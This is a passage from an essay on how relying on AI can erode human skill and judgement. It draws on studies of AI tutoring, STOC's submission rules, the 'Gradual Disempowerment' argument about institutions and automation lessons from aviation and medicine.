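Doctors who learned their work before AI at least had the skill in the first place. Students may never acquire it.

Bastani and colleagues published a trial in 2025 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook. A second had a chatbot running on GPT-4 that answered whatever they asked, and a third had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints scored 127% higher. Everyone then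 took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, and they didn't realise they had learned less. Pupils who had used the hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite scoring much higher in practice.

AI can also teach well. Kestin and colleagues, also in 2025, compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The instructors had built the tutor around their own lessons and designed it to guide students one step at a time.

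A Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI and learning, which Education Week described in November 2026, found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This is weak evidence for the confident policies on both sides, including the bans New York and Los Angeles announced in September.

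Adults can lose out in a similar way when they hand over a task whose value lies partly in doing it. Harford compares asking AI for a forecast with asking it for an essay, because however good the result is, the person who asked has not done the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less politically polarised, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. Reading an accurate forecast from a machine probably doesn't have that effect.

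### STOC's rules on understanding

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference has started using rules to protect understanding. For the 2027 edition, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the 2027 edition had 1,665 by November 2026.

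One practical reason to require authors to understand a proof that a computer can check is that reviewers have limited time, and a paper nobody has understood leaves all the work to them. Another is that a proof checker confirms that a theorem follows but doesn't show whether it was worth proving or what to try next. Researchers learn to judge those things largely by understanding earlier results. A video explanation is a weak test of understanding, since an author can rehearse one that AI has written. A separate group of theory faculty wants a stricter test, and has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them.

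These rules may work in a small profession that hands out its own rewards and can make them depend on understanding. Managers at a bank or a benefits office mostly want cases dealt with, and they have little reason to pay for understanding that doesn't speed things up.

### Gradual disempowerment

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and ideas need people who find them worth repeating. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI rebelling or exceeding its instructions. A company that waits for a manager's approval loses business to one that lets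 AI decide, and a government that fears its rivals also hands decisions to AI. These effects reinforce each other, because companies enriched by AI can press governments for rules that suit them.

Its economic part is close to Carvalho's argument about wages and power. What it adds concerns decisions. A person can defer to a machine for good reasons every time and still end up with no influence. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of loan applications and the officer who reviews them is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23% of cases:

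*AI right, officer wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%*

*AI wrong, officer right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%*

When the AI and a loan officer disagree, the AI is right 19 times out of 23, so an officer who always overrules it makes the bank's decisions worse. An officer who understands this will defer to the AI unless they have information about the applicant that the AI lacks, though the bank can still say that a human reviews every loan.

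History supports the argument about institutions less than it first seems to. Slave-owners needed the people they enslaved and treated them appallingly, so being needed isn't enough to be treated well. The way Norway and Alaska share their oil money suggests it may not be essential either. AI as Normal Technology also stresses that AI has its effects when people put it to use, which gives governments, firms and individuals many chances to shape the result. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition discourages people and institutions from taking those chances. So far their argument rests mostly on incentives, with little direct evidence, although some of it can be measured. If banks published how often their staff overrule the AI, and how often the staff are right to do so, outsiders could see whether human review still improved decisions.

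### Plato's complaint about writing

People have worried about this kind of loss since antiquity. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, a king of Egypt, as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise without being so.

Plato was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today can recite a long epic. But he didn't foresee that writing would let people follow arguments too long to remember, and correct them years later. We can therefore conclude little from the loss of a skill until we know what people do with the effort they save.

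The comparison with writing is weakest on judgement. A book stores words, but the reader still has to decide whether they are true and what to do about them. People who stopped memorising could go on judging, and had more material to judge. Someone who asks an AI what to do can stop judging as well. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot came closer to what Thamus feared than most readers of books have, while the Harvard students were more like people with a very good book.

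### Supervising work that one no longer does

Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to move into supervising AI. This would be a familiar kind of change, since office workers once stopped adding columns of figures and checked spreadsheets instead. But it would succeed only if people could supervise work they no longer practised.

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the rare emergencies that need the most skill. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. They pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Four years later the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

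Flying has nevertheless stayed very safe, partly because airlines make pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. So people can supervise work they rarely do if somebody pays for the practice. In medicine, keeping in practice need not do much harm. If radiologists read a tenth of all mammograms without AI, then on the Swedish figures they would catch 79.8% of cancers at screening instead of 80.5%, missing about seven more in every thousand cancers. They could avoid even that by practising on old mammograms whose outcomes are known. Ministers deciding whether to go to war and scientists choosing what to work on for the next five years have no comparable set of past cases with known right answers.

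Supervisors also don't have to judge individual cases better than the machine. A loan officer who is right less often than the AI can still help decide how many bad loans the bank should risk to avoid refusing a good customer. That choice again depends on how to weigh *B* and *C*, which the AI's 95% accuracy doesn't settle. But people learn how much *B* and *C* matter partly from the cases themselves. A doctor who has watched a healthy patient suffer through a needless treatment is likely to set the harm higher than an administrator who has only seen the percentage. If machines handle the cases, hospitals may have to send the people who set the thresholds back to the wards from time to time.
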